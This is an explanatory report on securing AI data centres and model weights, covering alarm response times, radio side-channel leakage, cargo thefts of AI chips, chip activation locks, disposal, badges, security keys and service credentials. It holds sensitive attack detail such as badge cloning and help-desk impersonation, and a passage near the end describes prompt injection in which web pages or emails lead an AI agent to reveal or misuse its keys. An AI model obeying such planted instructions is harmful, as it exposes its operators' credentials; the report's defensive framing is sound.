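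The SL5 draft requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible outside approved security containers, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in such containers and the room is empty. Servers can't normally run inside such containers, so the 5-minute limit seems to apply to server halls. The Intelligence Community specification allows 15 minutes even for accessible material if outer layers of security surround the room, but the SL5 draft omits this exception.

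Even a five-minute response can be too slow. Under the specification's rules for rooms abroad, walls reinforced with steel mesh or plywood should resist forced entry for five minutes, which seems to match the response time. But the specification normally places all sensors inside the room, where a motion sensor may not react until the intruder is through the wall. By then, the five minutes have passed. If only the cage and the server remain, as in the invented example, the thief needs another 270 seconds and the guards need 300 to arrive. An owner can close this gap by putting sensors in the surrounding corridors or strengthening the cage.

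The specification also covers alarm failures and false alarms. A failed sensor must sound an alarm until someone investigates, and backup power must last 24 hours. More than one false alarm in 30 days from any separately controlled part of the system triggers a technical investigation. A busy commercial site would struggle to stay within that limit, but it is a useful target because guards respond faster to alarms they trust.

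The SL5 draft has the company's own security chief or site security manager certify the room, which is a weakness. The task force is unsure how much assurance this provides compared with government accreditation. A manager under pressure to open a new hall could overlook a gap that an outside inspector would catch.

### Signals that pass through walls

A sealed room can still leak information. Changing currents in a chip create electromagnetic fields, some of which travel as radio waves, and changes in a computer's power use can show up on the supply line. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, adds fan power and processor noise to the sources an eavesdropper might measure. American security agencies call protection against such leakage TEMPEST.

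In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested radio leakage from five high-end consumer graphics processors. Parts of these processors emit steady radio signals whose strength changes as an AI model reads and writes memory, and different types of model layer produce different patterns. The researchers trained a neural network to interpret these patterns, using data from 141,000 runs. It identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. The attack worked from up to 6 metres away and through walls, with no access to the victim's machine. The researchers imagine an attacker posing as maintenance staff and walking along a corridor with the receiver in a backpack.

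The attack recovered the model's architecture but not its weights. An attacker can use the architecture to build a similar model and practise other attacks on it, but cannot run the original. The experiments also used consumer cards, whereas thousands of accelerators in a data hall produce overlapping signals that would probably be harder to separate. Leakage is therefore a less urgent threat to weights than someone copying the file. It is more worrying for secret keys, because even a slow leak could expose one.

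The SL5 draft requires radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning for Red Zones, and shielded racks for systems in the weight enclave. The racks must meet the US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which requires at least 100 decibels of filtering on power lines from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels of filtering or shielding reduces a signal's power tenfold, so 100 decibels reduces it by a factor of ten billion. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of distance, so shielding a rack to 100 decibels weakens its radio signals as much as moving an eavesdropper from 6 metres away to 600 kilometres.

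Small openings can ruin that performance. The specification requires tests around the entire door frame, air ducts, filters and accessible joints, and uses the lowest result as the score for the whole enclosure. A worn door seal or a new cable hole can undo the protection without any visible sign, so the operator has to repeat the measurements after changes. Cooling makes the enclosure harder to protect, because a densely packed AI rack needs large openings or pipes to remove its heat.

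Foil in the walls is cheaper but offers less protection. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the foil-lined partitions in the Intelligence Community's building specification do not meet the NSA requirement, which calls for shielding on all six sides and special doors and filters. A builder whose contract cites both documents may therefore install the wrong shielding. The SL5 task force has not decided whether racks need the full NSA performance or something weaker.

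The Foundation for American Innovation notes that ordinary data-centre standards rarely require enough control of these emissions. Most owners can reasonably start by placing sensitive machines well away from public corridors and neighbours. The 6-metre figure is the range of one experiment and can't be taken as a safe distance. Full shielding makes sense for a weight enclave that states are likely to target. It should be in the original building plans, because the Intelligence Community warns that adding it later costs significantly more.

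### Guards, cameras, locks and sensors

These measures catch different people, so replacing one with another can create a gap.

| Measure | What it catches well | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Someone behaving oddly, a tailgater, a contractor in the wrong aisle | Anything that happens between patrols |
| Camera | Who entered, what they carried, whether an alarm is real | Events that nobody is watching, work hidden behind a rack |
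| Electronic rack lock | An authorised person opening the wrong rack | Someone using a borrowed credential, a rack left open |
| Door contact | A door opening or staying open | A hole in the wall or mesh |
| Motion sensor | Anyone moving in an empty room | An insider working among colleagues |

Guards are the only measure in the table that can physically stop a thief, but patrols are a poor way to detect one. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a US defence checklist, says that random checks of a secure room every four hours may be adequate if a risk assessment supports them, but that sensors are preferable because they detect intruders immediately. The invented theft takes about six minutes once the thief is past the fence, so a single patrol at a random moment in each four-hour period would coincide with it only about 2.6% of the time.

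Motion sensors suit rooms that are empty at night but are of little use in a hall where technicians work around the clock. The STIG Viewer checklist requires them when a room is closed or when no cleared employee is watching it continuously. It also allows detectors that combine two technologies, such as ultrasound and infrared, if either can raise the alarm alone. If the alarm required both, an intruder could avoid setting it off by fooling only one.

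Cameras are most useful when a sensor directs a guard to the right one, because few people can watch forty quiet screens for eight hours and notice the one that changes. The most secure rooms may not have cameras inside, because a hacked camera could show an attacker what is on the screens in the room. The SL5 draft bans conferencing cameras and microphones from Red Zones, and the Intelligence Community specification permits audio or video in an alarm system only with countermeasures and special approval. Such rooms rely more on cameras outside the door, rack records and people watching each other.

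For an ordinary server hall, a good first combination is a sensor on an outer layer, a camera that shows what triggered it, and guards close enough to respond. Electronic rack locks should come next, because the outer layers don't protect against people who already have permission to enter.

### Renting part of a shared hall

Tenants in a shared hall all use the landlord's fence, lobby and vestibule, so one tenant's technician can walk through all three with a valid badge and start an attack at another tenant's cage. In the invented example, an alarm at the start of that attack leaves 270 seconds, but the guards take 300. Timely detection is therefore zero, compared with 99% when the same building had a sole owner and the attacker was an outsider. If the tenant adds 60 seconds of delay to the cage, an alarm there leaves 330 seconds, and one sensor with 90% reliability raises timely detection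 to 90%.

A tenant in a shared data centre should treat its cage as its outer security boundary. The mesh needs to continue above the suspended ceiling and below the raised floor, where neighbours may otherwise be able to cross between cages. Alarms from the tenant's own sensors should go directly to the tenant, because a landlord's guard cannot easily tell whether a person in the aisle belongs at that rack. Solid panels would also stop neighbours from photographing screens and equipment labels, but the cooling engineers have to approve them first.

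The Intelligence Community's specification was written for government rooms, but some of its rules are useful for shared buildings. It recommends identifying the other occupants and generally requires sensors on walls shared with less protected areas. Pipes and cables serving neighbours should not pass through the secure room without special approval, since they give outsiders a reason to ask for access. The secure room's occupant needs a formal agreement with the landlord to count the landlord's controls as part of its own security.

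That agreement should state how quickly guards will respond, who holds keys to the cage, who can silence its alarm and when the landlord's staff may enter without an escort. Emergency access is the hardest term to negotiate. A landlord can't wait for a tenant's employee to arrive while water leaks onto a power cable, but "emergency" can gradually come to include routine maintenance. The tenant can detect this by comparing the cage's door records with the landlord's work orders every week. The tenant should also ask for a timed response drill, because the response time in the contract may never have been tested.

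Even a perfect cage leaves a tenant exposed through shared power and cooling. A neighbour or contractor who can reach that equipment may be able to shut down the tenant's servers without approaching them, and electrical signals may leak through a shared supply. The SL5 task force has not settled how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression, even between separate Red Zones. A university renting racks for published models can probably accept that uncertainty. A laboratory with unreleased weights that a state wants should rent or build its own room with separate power and cooling.

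## Protecting AI chips in transit, in storage and at disposal

A server being moved by road has no fence, vestibule or cage around it, and the nearest guards may be an hour away. Servers also travel together on pallets, so a thief with a truck can take several racks' worth at once.

### The thefts of 2026

Technology executives and investigators who spoke to NBC News estimate that thieves took more than $100 million of data-centre equipment in transit in the United States between June and late October 2026. NBC itself identified about two dozen such thefts since 2025, according to *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises NBC's investigation.

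Other totals are similar. CarrierAtlas' *Broker Fraud & Vetting* links a figure of $111 million to Jeff Pape, who oversees transportation at a division of US Bank. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that Overhaul, a supply-chain risk firm, has tracked more than $150 million in losses since it began counting. These totals probably include many of the same loads, so adding them would overstate the losses. Overhaul sells freight-monitoring software, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

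Some of the thefts were violent. Wilkins relays one case in which a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a data-centre site in Georgia. The trailer was found a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. In another case, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after someone rammed its escort and manipulated its GPS tracker. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* also reports a single loss of $38 million in Reno, Nevada.

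The evidence for the ramming attacks is weaker than the headlines suggest, as much of it comes from one private investigator, Gerardo Pachuca. According to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026), *Wired* could not verify two attacks he described in California because he withheld details of open cases, but two other people in the freight industry had heard about them.

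Most thieves seem to prefer to use deception or target unguarded trailers. CargoNet, a business that collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada, recorded 547 thefts of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, a third fewer than a year earlier. But thefts of goods worth at least $1 million rose from nine to 19. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports that many of those 19 involved expensive electronics and data-centre materials.

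In a fictitious pickup, a thief collects a load by deception, typically by posing as the trucking company hired to move it. These pickups made up 25% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). The totals imply that the number of fictitious pickups fell slightly, from about 147 to 137, and that their share rose because other kinds of theft fell more sharply.

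Cargo thieves usually start by hijacking an email account, often through phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up a password. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026), a release from CargoNet's parent company, explains that thieves can use the account to learn which loads are valuable and who is moving them. They can then impersonate the people involved and change the shipping details. Verisk also notes that equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary dry freight, with ordinary security.

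### From the factory to the rack

The remedy is a chain of custody, which records who holds the hardware at all times and requires a check at each handover. Each check can miss problems that another check has to catch.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the carrier | A company with no record or no insurance | A thief using a reputable carrier's name |
| Confirming the pickup by a second channel | An impostor with a hijacked email account | A dishonest driver from the real carrier |
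| Numbered seals on the doors | Someone opening the load on the way | Theft of the whole trailer, a copied seal |
| Independent trackers | A detour or an unplanned stop | False or jammed signals, a tracker thrown away |
| Serial-number check | Missing or swapped units | An altered unit with the right number |
| Inspection on arrival | Damage, wrong parts, visible additions | Altered software or a changed chip |
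| Locked and counted spares | Parts disappearing one at a time | Misuse of a part after someone signs it out |

Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, describes a case in which several of these steps might have helped. On 29 August, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets in Oakland for delivery to Fort Worth. The driver went south and made several stops, each lasting hours, before investigators lost the trail in San Bernardino County. The victim went to the police 15 days after the pickup. Police have not confirmed the hardware's value or said whether the carrier was an impostor.

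If the driver was an impostor, a phone call to the real carrier could have exposed the fraud, provided the warehouse used a number from the original contract and not one from a recent email, which the thief may have written. If the driver really worked for the carrier, the call would not have helped, but an alarm for any unplanned stop longer than 30 minutes still could have. Someone with the authority to call the police at once has to monitor that alarm.

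Checks at the warehouse door can also miss thefts that begin after pickup. Verisk warns that a criminal can bypass controls that cover only the choice of carrier by changing the delivery address after the goods have left. CarrierAtlas describes thefts in which vehicles blocked the escorts, and the drivers then followed new instructions that looked genuine and delivered the goods to the thieves' warehouse, perhaps without knowing it. Pachuca and two others in the industry suspect instead that the drivers in the California cases took part, since the trucks kept going after the crashes and the drivers have not reappeared.

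The two accounts call for different controls. An honest driver needs a firm rule never to accept a new destination without calling a known number to confirm it. That rule won't stop a dishonest driver, so someone outside the truck also has to track its location. An owner should pay for both controls, because neither costs much compared with the load. A precaution that adds $5,000 to the price of moving $10 million of servers pays for itself if it prevents one theft in every 2,000 trips.

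A thief can use a transmitter to drown out or imitate the faint satellite signals that a GPS tracker relies on. Adding a second device that estimates its position from mobile-phone masts makes this harder, and the monitoring centre should treat a disagreement between the two as an alarm. Placement also matters. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* reports that investigators could trace a trailer of stolen copper wire to the Chicago area because its built-in tracker kept transmitting. In the $13 million theft, the thieves left the trailer behind, so a tracker inside one of the pallets would have been more useful.

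An escort car mainly helps detect an attack. It can't stop a truck whose driver wants to leave, and one collision puts it out of action. The monitoring centre should therefore treat any collision or loss of contact as a theft in progress, and the truck should drive to a guarded stop chosen in advance. If the truck goes anywhere else, the centre should alert the police within minutes.

Using trailers without branding is probably the cheapest precaution. In September 2026, thieves stole two trailers from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company, one of which had Nvidia branding. According to Rogelberg, they broke in, found the sand that PlusAI uses to imitate real loads, and abandoned both trailers.

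Hardware is no safer in storage than in transit. Warehouses and distribution centres were the most common places for cargo theft in the third quarter, ahead of truck stops. Rogelberg reports that in December 2024 thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse, one day before the chips were due to be delivered to the server maker Supermicro. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to limit who can see delivery schedules and to store valuable stock as briefly as possible.

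Inside the data centre, spare parts are easier to steal than installed ones because nothing stops working when they disappear. They belong in a locked cage with a log of every serial number. Counting boxes may not reveal that a technician has swapped a good card for a dead one, so staff should sometimes open boxes and run the cards during stock checks.

### Theft for resale and tampering before delivery

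Unlike a thief who wants to sell a server, an attacker who wants to spy through it needs it to reach its buyer on time and in working order. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe US National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment in transit, adding hidden devices and sending it on to the buyers.

An altered server may pass a visual check and then run for years, whereas the receiving clerk notices a missing crate on the day of delivery. The clerk will probably sign for a load that arrives six hours late if its seals are intact and every serial number is correct, so the security team should ask where the truck was and keep the servers off the network until they have tested them.

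The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for closer inspection of a sample of the hardware, using X-rays and electrical tests. An X-ray image shows the layers inside a circuit board, so an inspector can compare it with an image of a board known to be good to look for added components or connections. Electrical tests, which compare measurements such as power draw and resistance, may reveal an addition that is hard to see but could miss a small device that stays dormant during the test. Neither method does much to detect altered software, which needs a separate check through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it is running.

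Both tests also depend on the reference board being unaltered. If an attacker altered the design at the factory, the reference board may contain the same addition as all the others. Buying it through a different supplier reduces that risk, unless every supplier uses the same factory.

The usefulness of sampling depends on how many machines the attacker altered. If the test never misses an altered server, then approximately

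chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share inspected)^(number altered)

Suppose a laboratory inspects 50 servers from a delivery of 1,000. If someone at the factory altered 100 of them, the laboratory is over 99% likely to find at least one. If the attacker altered only five, the chance falls to 23%, and if they altered only one, it is 5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five altered servers, the laboratory would need to inspect about 450.

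Sampling therefore protects well against a compromised production line but poorly against someone who tampers with a few chosen machines in a depot. A laboratory should test every server that will go into its weight enclave and sample the rest. It should choose the sample at random after delivery, so that an attacker can't avoid the machines due for testing. It should also avoid telling suppliers which machines are for the enclave, so that an attacker can't target them.

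### Making a stolen chip useless

Custody controls are meant to prevent theft. Another approach is to make stolen chips worthless to the thief, as phone makers have done with handsets that do not work without the owner's account.

An activation lock stops a new chip from running until it receives a message signed with a secret key. The owner sends that message only once the chip is in its rack, so a chip stolen in transit never starts. An expiring licence also protects chips already in use. The owner or manufacturer renews the licence at set intervals, such as every 30 days, and a chip stolen from the rack stops running when its current licence expires.

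The lock has to be part of the chip. If it is in the server's replaceable software, a thief can bypass it by moving the chip to another server or rewriting the software. Thieves also have to know about the lock beforehand for it to deter them from stealing a shipment.

How much theft this would prevent depends on what thieves take and where they sell it. Morales (2026) suggests in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists* that such specialised equipment is already hard to sell. But Verisk counts enterprise technology among goods with established resale markets, and the rising losses make its view more convincing. One possible market is China, where American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips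 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI did not attribute any of this to cargo theft, so a link between the thefts and the smuggling is only suspected.

A lock on AI chips would also not disable much of what thieves steal, because networking equipment, cooling equipment and copper wire work whether or not the chips are locked. In April 2026, thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 network switch modules on their way from Mississippi to Texas, according to TechSpot. Police have since recovered cooling equipment, server switches and copper wire stolen in other thefts.

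### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server times the reply. Because the signal has to travel both ways,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 11,800 kilometres from Dallas, would need at least 79 milliseconds to reply to a server there, however good its connection.

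Someone faking a chip's location can delay its reply but can't make it arrive faster than light could carry it, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. This works well for showing that a chip has not left the country, but poorly for finding one in a warehouse across town. Slow networks make the method less reliable, because a chip that hasn't moved may appear to be abroad if its connection is congested. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since a computer near the server could then answer in its place.

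In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service that customers can install to see where their chips are. Reuters reported at the time that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia would offer it first for its Blackwell chips. The service may help an owner keep track of a large fleet, but a thief can leave the software off. Nvidia also said that its chips contain no kill switch, so the service does not stop a stolen chip from working.

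US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before companies export them, and exporters would have to report chips that end up somewhere other than their intended destination. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It targets smuggling, so it would not directly cover chips shipped within the US, such as from California to a data centre in Texas. Manufacturers might still put the same mechanism in every chip to avoid making two versions.

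### Objections to locks and location checks

False lockouts are the most practical worry. If 100,000 chips renew their licences every month and one renewal in 10,000 fails, ten working chips stop each month. In a large training run, where thousands of chips work in step, one stopped chip can halt the whole job. A fault in the licence server could stop every chip. Operators can reduce the risk by renewing well before the deadline, staggering expiry dates and allowing a grace period. A thief gets the same grace period, but a chip that will work for only another month is still hard to sell for a good price.

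Location records can also reveal where a customer's machines are and how many it has, which is sensitive information for a laboratory and even more so for a foreign government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Confirming only that a chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Dallas reveals less than giving its street address, and the owner could run this check without telling the manufacturer. Keeping the result private in this way would work for detecting theft, but it would not satisfy a government looking for smuggled chips, because the smuggler may be the owner.

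The most serious objection is that a lock gives attackers a new target. Someone who stole the key used to sign the permissions could disable thousands of chips at once or demand money to leave them running. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Giving each owner a separate key would limit the damage to one fleet. If the lock could only block a chip's first activation, an attacker couldn't use it to stop chips already running.

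A one-time activation lock controlled by the owner seems to offer the best trade-off against theft in transit. If the lock fails, it delays the installation of a chip that is not yet in use. Expiring licences protect against theft from a guarded rack, which is rarer, and they put running work at risk every month, so most operators have little reason to want them.

### Disposal

Hardware usually gets much less attention when it leaves a site than when it arrives. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million after the firm hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The moving company sold equipment on, and some of it ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still readable.

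A drive discarded from an AI data centre may hold part of a model checkpoint. NIST's guidance on disposal, SP 800-88, distinguishes three levels of sanitization. Clearing removes data with ordinary commands and protects against simple recovery tools. Purging should prevent even a well-equipped laboratory from recovering the data, while leaving the drive usable. Destroying the drive, such as by shredding or melting it, prevents both recovery and reuse.

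Overwriting a solid-state drive can leave old data in spare memory cells that the computer cannot address. Erasing the encryption key is faster and makes the data in those cells unreadable too, but it works only if the drive encrypted everything from the first day and nobody kept a copy of the key. For published models, purging is enough and lets a university resell the drives. For unreleased weights, an operator should erase the key and then shred the drive, since the weights are worth far more than the drive's resale price.

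Keys and passwords can also survive in a server's network cards and in the small processor that lets administrators control it remotely, because both have permanent storage. The fast memory on an AI chip loses its contents without power. Staff should erase the permanent storage and revoke the machine's credentials on every system that accepts them, so that a buyer of the old server can't log in with any key the staff missed.

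Failed parts are the most likely to leave the operator's control with data still on them. A broken drive may not respond to an erase command even though a laboratory can still read its contents, and manufacturers often want faulty parts back under warranty. Before buying drives, the operator should negotiate the right to keep and destroy any that fail. When a manufacturer needs a faulty AI chip back to diagnose the fault, staff should remove any attached storage and revoke the chip's credentials before returning it.

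Before selling, returning or scrapping a robot, the owner should also erase any Wi-Fi passwords, maps and recordings stored on it and unlink it from the account that controls it. That may not be enough for a model like Unitree's G1, because a scrapped robot could still hold the encryption keys that all units shared.

Failures at disposal go unnoticed unless the operator looks for them. Comparing the serial numbers that left the racks with those on the destruction certificates will reveal missing drives, but a dishonest contractor can certify that it destroyed drives it sold. Sending an employee to watch the shredding is therefore better. An operator can also search resale sites for its own serial numbers, buy back any drives it finds and check whether they still hold readable data.

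## Issuing, storing and revoking keys and credentials

When somebody asks for access, the owner checks who they are, issues a credential, renews it from time to time and eventually revokes it, for example before selling an old server that uses it. An attacker will look for the step the owner handles worst.

### Checking who is asking

A mistake in the first identity check is hard to correct later, because every door and server will then accept the wrong person's credentials. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise fraud, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The background check confirmed that the identity was real, but not that it belonged to him. His work laptop began loading malware as soon as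 he received it. KnowBe4 said he did not access its data.

Employers can close most of this gap by handing over the first badge and login in person, after checking the new employee's face against an official photo ID. A video call is a weaker check because software can now alter a face during the call. Remote staff may have to travel to an office once, which is a small burden for anyone who will have access to model weights.

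The issuer should record every card, key and account a person receives, because whoever later revokes that person's access will need the list. An employee who can use the badge printer without anyone else's approval can make badges for people who don't exist. Requiring two people to authorise each new badge reduces that risk.

### Door badges and their readers

The simplest contactless badges transmit a fixed number to any reader that powers them, including a copying device in a stranger's bag. The door's reader can't distinguish the copy from the original. Some later cards encrypted the exchange, but researchers broke one of the most popular designs, MIFARE Classic, in 2008.

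Replacing weak cards takes years. In March 2024, researchers disclosed that they could forge cards for the Saflok locks on about three million hotel doors. Many of these locks used MIFARE Classic cards. The manufacturer had started upgrading the locks in November 2023 but had finished only 36% by the time of the disclosure.

A modern encrypted card contains a secret key that it never transmits. The reader sends a random number, the card uses its key to calculate a reply, and the reader checks the reply. An eavesdropper who records the reply can't reuse it, because the reader sends a different number each time.

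Sites often lose their protection against badge copying through their settings. Some never replace the manufacturer's default keys, which other people know. Others set their readers to accept old cards during a changeover and never turn that setting off, so a thief can still copy an old badge. Trying an old card on every door is a quick way to find the readers that still accept one.

The wiring between a badge reader and the door controller also needs protection. Many readers use an old connection called Wiegand, which sends badge numbers unencrypted. Someone who takes the reader off the wall can record numbers from the wires and replay them later, however secure the cards are. A newer standard, OSDP, can encrypt this link and lets the controller detect when a reader stops responding. Encryption is optional in OSDP, so the buyer should ask the installer to demonstrate that it is on.

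A badge, however secure, works for anyone who borrows it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires multi-factor authentication in vestibules partly because of credential sharing. A PIN does little to prevent sharing because an employee can lend it along with the badge, while a fingerprint is much harder to lend.

### Biometrics

A biometric reader compares a scan of a body feature, such as a fingerprint or iris, with a stored template and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. A stricter threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more employees with cuts or dry skin.

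A fingerprint works better alongside a badge than as a replacement for it, because the badge identifies which template the reader should check. Suppose a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any one template. If the stranger also has to present a stolen badge, the reader makes one comparison and the chance of a false match is 0.01%. If the reader instead searches the templates of all 500 employees, the chance is about 4.9%.

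Biometrics are also hard to revoke, because an employee can't replace a leaked fingerprint. People leave fingerprints on cups and show their faces in public, where attackers can copy them, so the scanner has to check that it is measuring a living person. Storing each employee's biometric template on their card avoids the need for a central database that attackers could steal. The site also needs another way in for people whose fingerprints the scanner can't read. Guards should check people just as carefully on that route, or intruders will use it by claiming that their fingerprints don't work.

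### How a security key resists phishing

People can type passwords into the wrong website. Codes sent by text message or generated by an app don't fix this weakness, because a fake login page can pass the code to the real site within seconds.

A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to it wirelessly. It works as follows:

1. When an employee registers the device with a site, the device generates a pair of keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.
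2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a new random number.
3. The browser adds the address of the site it is really connected to and passes the request to the device.
4. The employee touches the device, and often enters a PIN, to approve the login.
5. The device signs the challenge together with the site's identity and returns the signature.
6. The site checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

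If an employee opens a convincing copy of the company's login page, the fake site can forward a genuine challenge, but the browser attaches the fake site's address to it. The device then either finds no private key for that address or produces a signature that the real site rejects, so the attack fails even if the employee notices nothing wrong. The attacker can't reuse a recorded signature either, because the next login uses a different challenge.

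In the summer of 2022, similar phishing messages reached staff at Twilio, a communications company, and Cloudflare, a network company. At Twilio, attackers used stolen passwords to reach customer data. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords on the fake page, but Cloudflare reported that the attackers could not log in because every employee used a security key. The companies differed in other ways, but the attackers had working passwords at both, so the keys probably explain the different outcomes.

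Passkeys use the same method but usually store the private key in a phone or computer, and many copy it between devices through a cloud account. That makes them cheaper and easier to replace, but someone who takes over the cloud account may also get the passkeys. A separate hardware key is worth the trouble for administrators and people who handle model weights.

### What a security key does not stop

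After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a session token, a temporary credential that saves the user from signing in again for every page. An attacker who copies the token can often use the account without the security key. Short sessions and asking for the key again before a sensitive action both limit the damage. Some systems now tie the session to a second private key inside the laptop, which makes a copied token useless on another machine.

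None of this helps much if the attacker controls the laptop. Malicious software can wait until the employee logs in and then act through their session. It can also get the employee to touch their security key for a request that seems routine but approves something else, because most keys have no screen to show what the user is signing. Administrators should therefore do sensitive work on a separate laptop with no email and very little software.

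A third way to get around a key or password is to have a help desk reset it. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 attack. Clorox alleges that a caller asked for password and login resets and that Cognizant's staff agreed without checking who was calling. It puts its losses at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility for Clorox's security. If a help desk can't tell employees from strangers over the phone, a stranger can get past the company's other protections by calling it.

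Giving every employee two security keys at the start makes most resets unnecessary, because the spare can approve a replacement. If someone loses both, they should repeat something like the original identity check, such as meeting a manager who knows them. The system should notify the employee on every known device and delay access to sensitive systems for a day. These steps are annoying for an honest researcher with a deadline, so the help desk needs a manager who will support it when it refuses an exception.

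The company should also turn off weaker login methods. If an account still accepts text-message codes, an attacker can use a fake login page to tell the user that the security key isn't working and ask for a code instead.

### Credentials for machines and AI agents

Programs also need to log in. A service account is an account for a program rather than a person, such as the one a backup program uses to read storage. The program may run when nobody is there to touch a security key, so programmers often give the account a long-lasting secret that the program reads from a file.

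Secret keys frequently end up in source code. A programmer pastes one in for a quick test, then shares the code. Deleting the line later isn't enough because the code's history still contains the key, so the owner has to revoke it. In November 2025 the security firm Wiz reported that 65% of the leading private AI companies it examined had leaked working secrets on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Wiz sells tools for finding such leaks, but the figure covers only secrets that it verified. Automatic scanners can block many keys before the code leaves a programmer's machine.

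Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which means continuously authenticating and authorising every user, device, application and workflow instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. Under this approach, each program has its own service account, with access to only the data it needs. If ten programs share one account, nobody can tell from the logs which of them copied a file, and revoking the account stops all ten.

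AI agents make keys harder to protect because they read text from outside and act on it. A web page or email can contain instructions that cause an agent to reveal its keys or use them for the wrong purpose. Keeping keys out of the agent's reach is therefore safer than telling it to keep them secret. The agent can send its request to a separate program, which checks the request against a list of allowed actions and adds the key itself. An attacker may still trick the agent into misusing an allowed action, but can't steal the key and use it elsewhere. Agents also need their own identities, because an agent that uses an employee's login has all of that employee's permissions, and its actions are recorded under the employee's name.

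Expiry dates limit the damage from leaked keys. A digital certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or machine until a stated date. If a thief copies a certificate and its private key at a random moment, they will work for another 45 days on average if the certificate lasts 90 days, or 30 minutes if it lasts an hour. But short lifetimes make every machine depend on the issuing server. With one-hour certificates, programs across the site start to fail if that server is down for longer than an hour, so operators need a backup issuer and should probably begin with lifetimes of a day or more. Short lifetimes also don't help while the thief still controls the machine, because the machine will keep requesting new certificates.

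### Two thefts at suppliers

In September 2025, the American software company Salesloft described a data theft involving Drift, its AI chat agent for websites. Between March and June, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. In August, the attacker used those tokens to copy the customers' data.

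Cloudflare, one of those customers, said in a statement that the attacker had copied text from its support cases between 12 and 17 August. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into these cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Security keys on Cloudflare's staff accounts could not have prevented the theft, because the attacker didn't need to log in as an employee. Tighter limits on what Drift's token could read and an alarm for unusually large downloads would have helped.

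OpenAI disclosed a smaller case in November 2025. An attacker had entered the systems of Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel traced the intrusion to phishing by text message. The attacker exported customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but OpenAI said the data included no passwords, keys or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned its customers to expect phishing. The warning was sensible because attackers could use the exported data to target people who hold OpenAI keys.

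### Storing the most important keys

A company may have one key that signs every employee's certificate and another that decrypts all its backups of model weights. A hardware security module is a tamper-protected device that uses such keys without releasing them. A server sends the module a certificate to sign and receives the signature, so an intruder who copies everything on the server still doesn't have the key.

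Buyers can compare modules using the American government's FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four levels. The SL5 draft requires at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. At that level, a module must erase its secrets in response to certain kinds of tampering. The draft also calls for AI chips in a weight enclave to keep their own keys in a part of the chip that the server can't read.

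A module can't detect fraudulent requests, so an intruder who controls the server can keep requesting signatures until someone notices. The operator should limit how many signatures the module makes in a day and compare the module's signature count with the number of certificates the company meant to issue.

### Splitting a key among custodians

The module can fail, so the owner needs a backup of the master key. A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split the backup among five custodians so that any three can recover the key together, but any two learn nothing about it. This is safer than giving one person the whole backup, and unlike cutting the key into five pieces, it still works if one custodian's share is lost.

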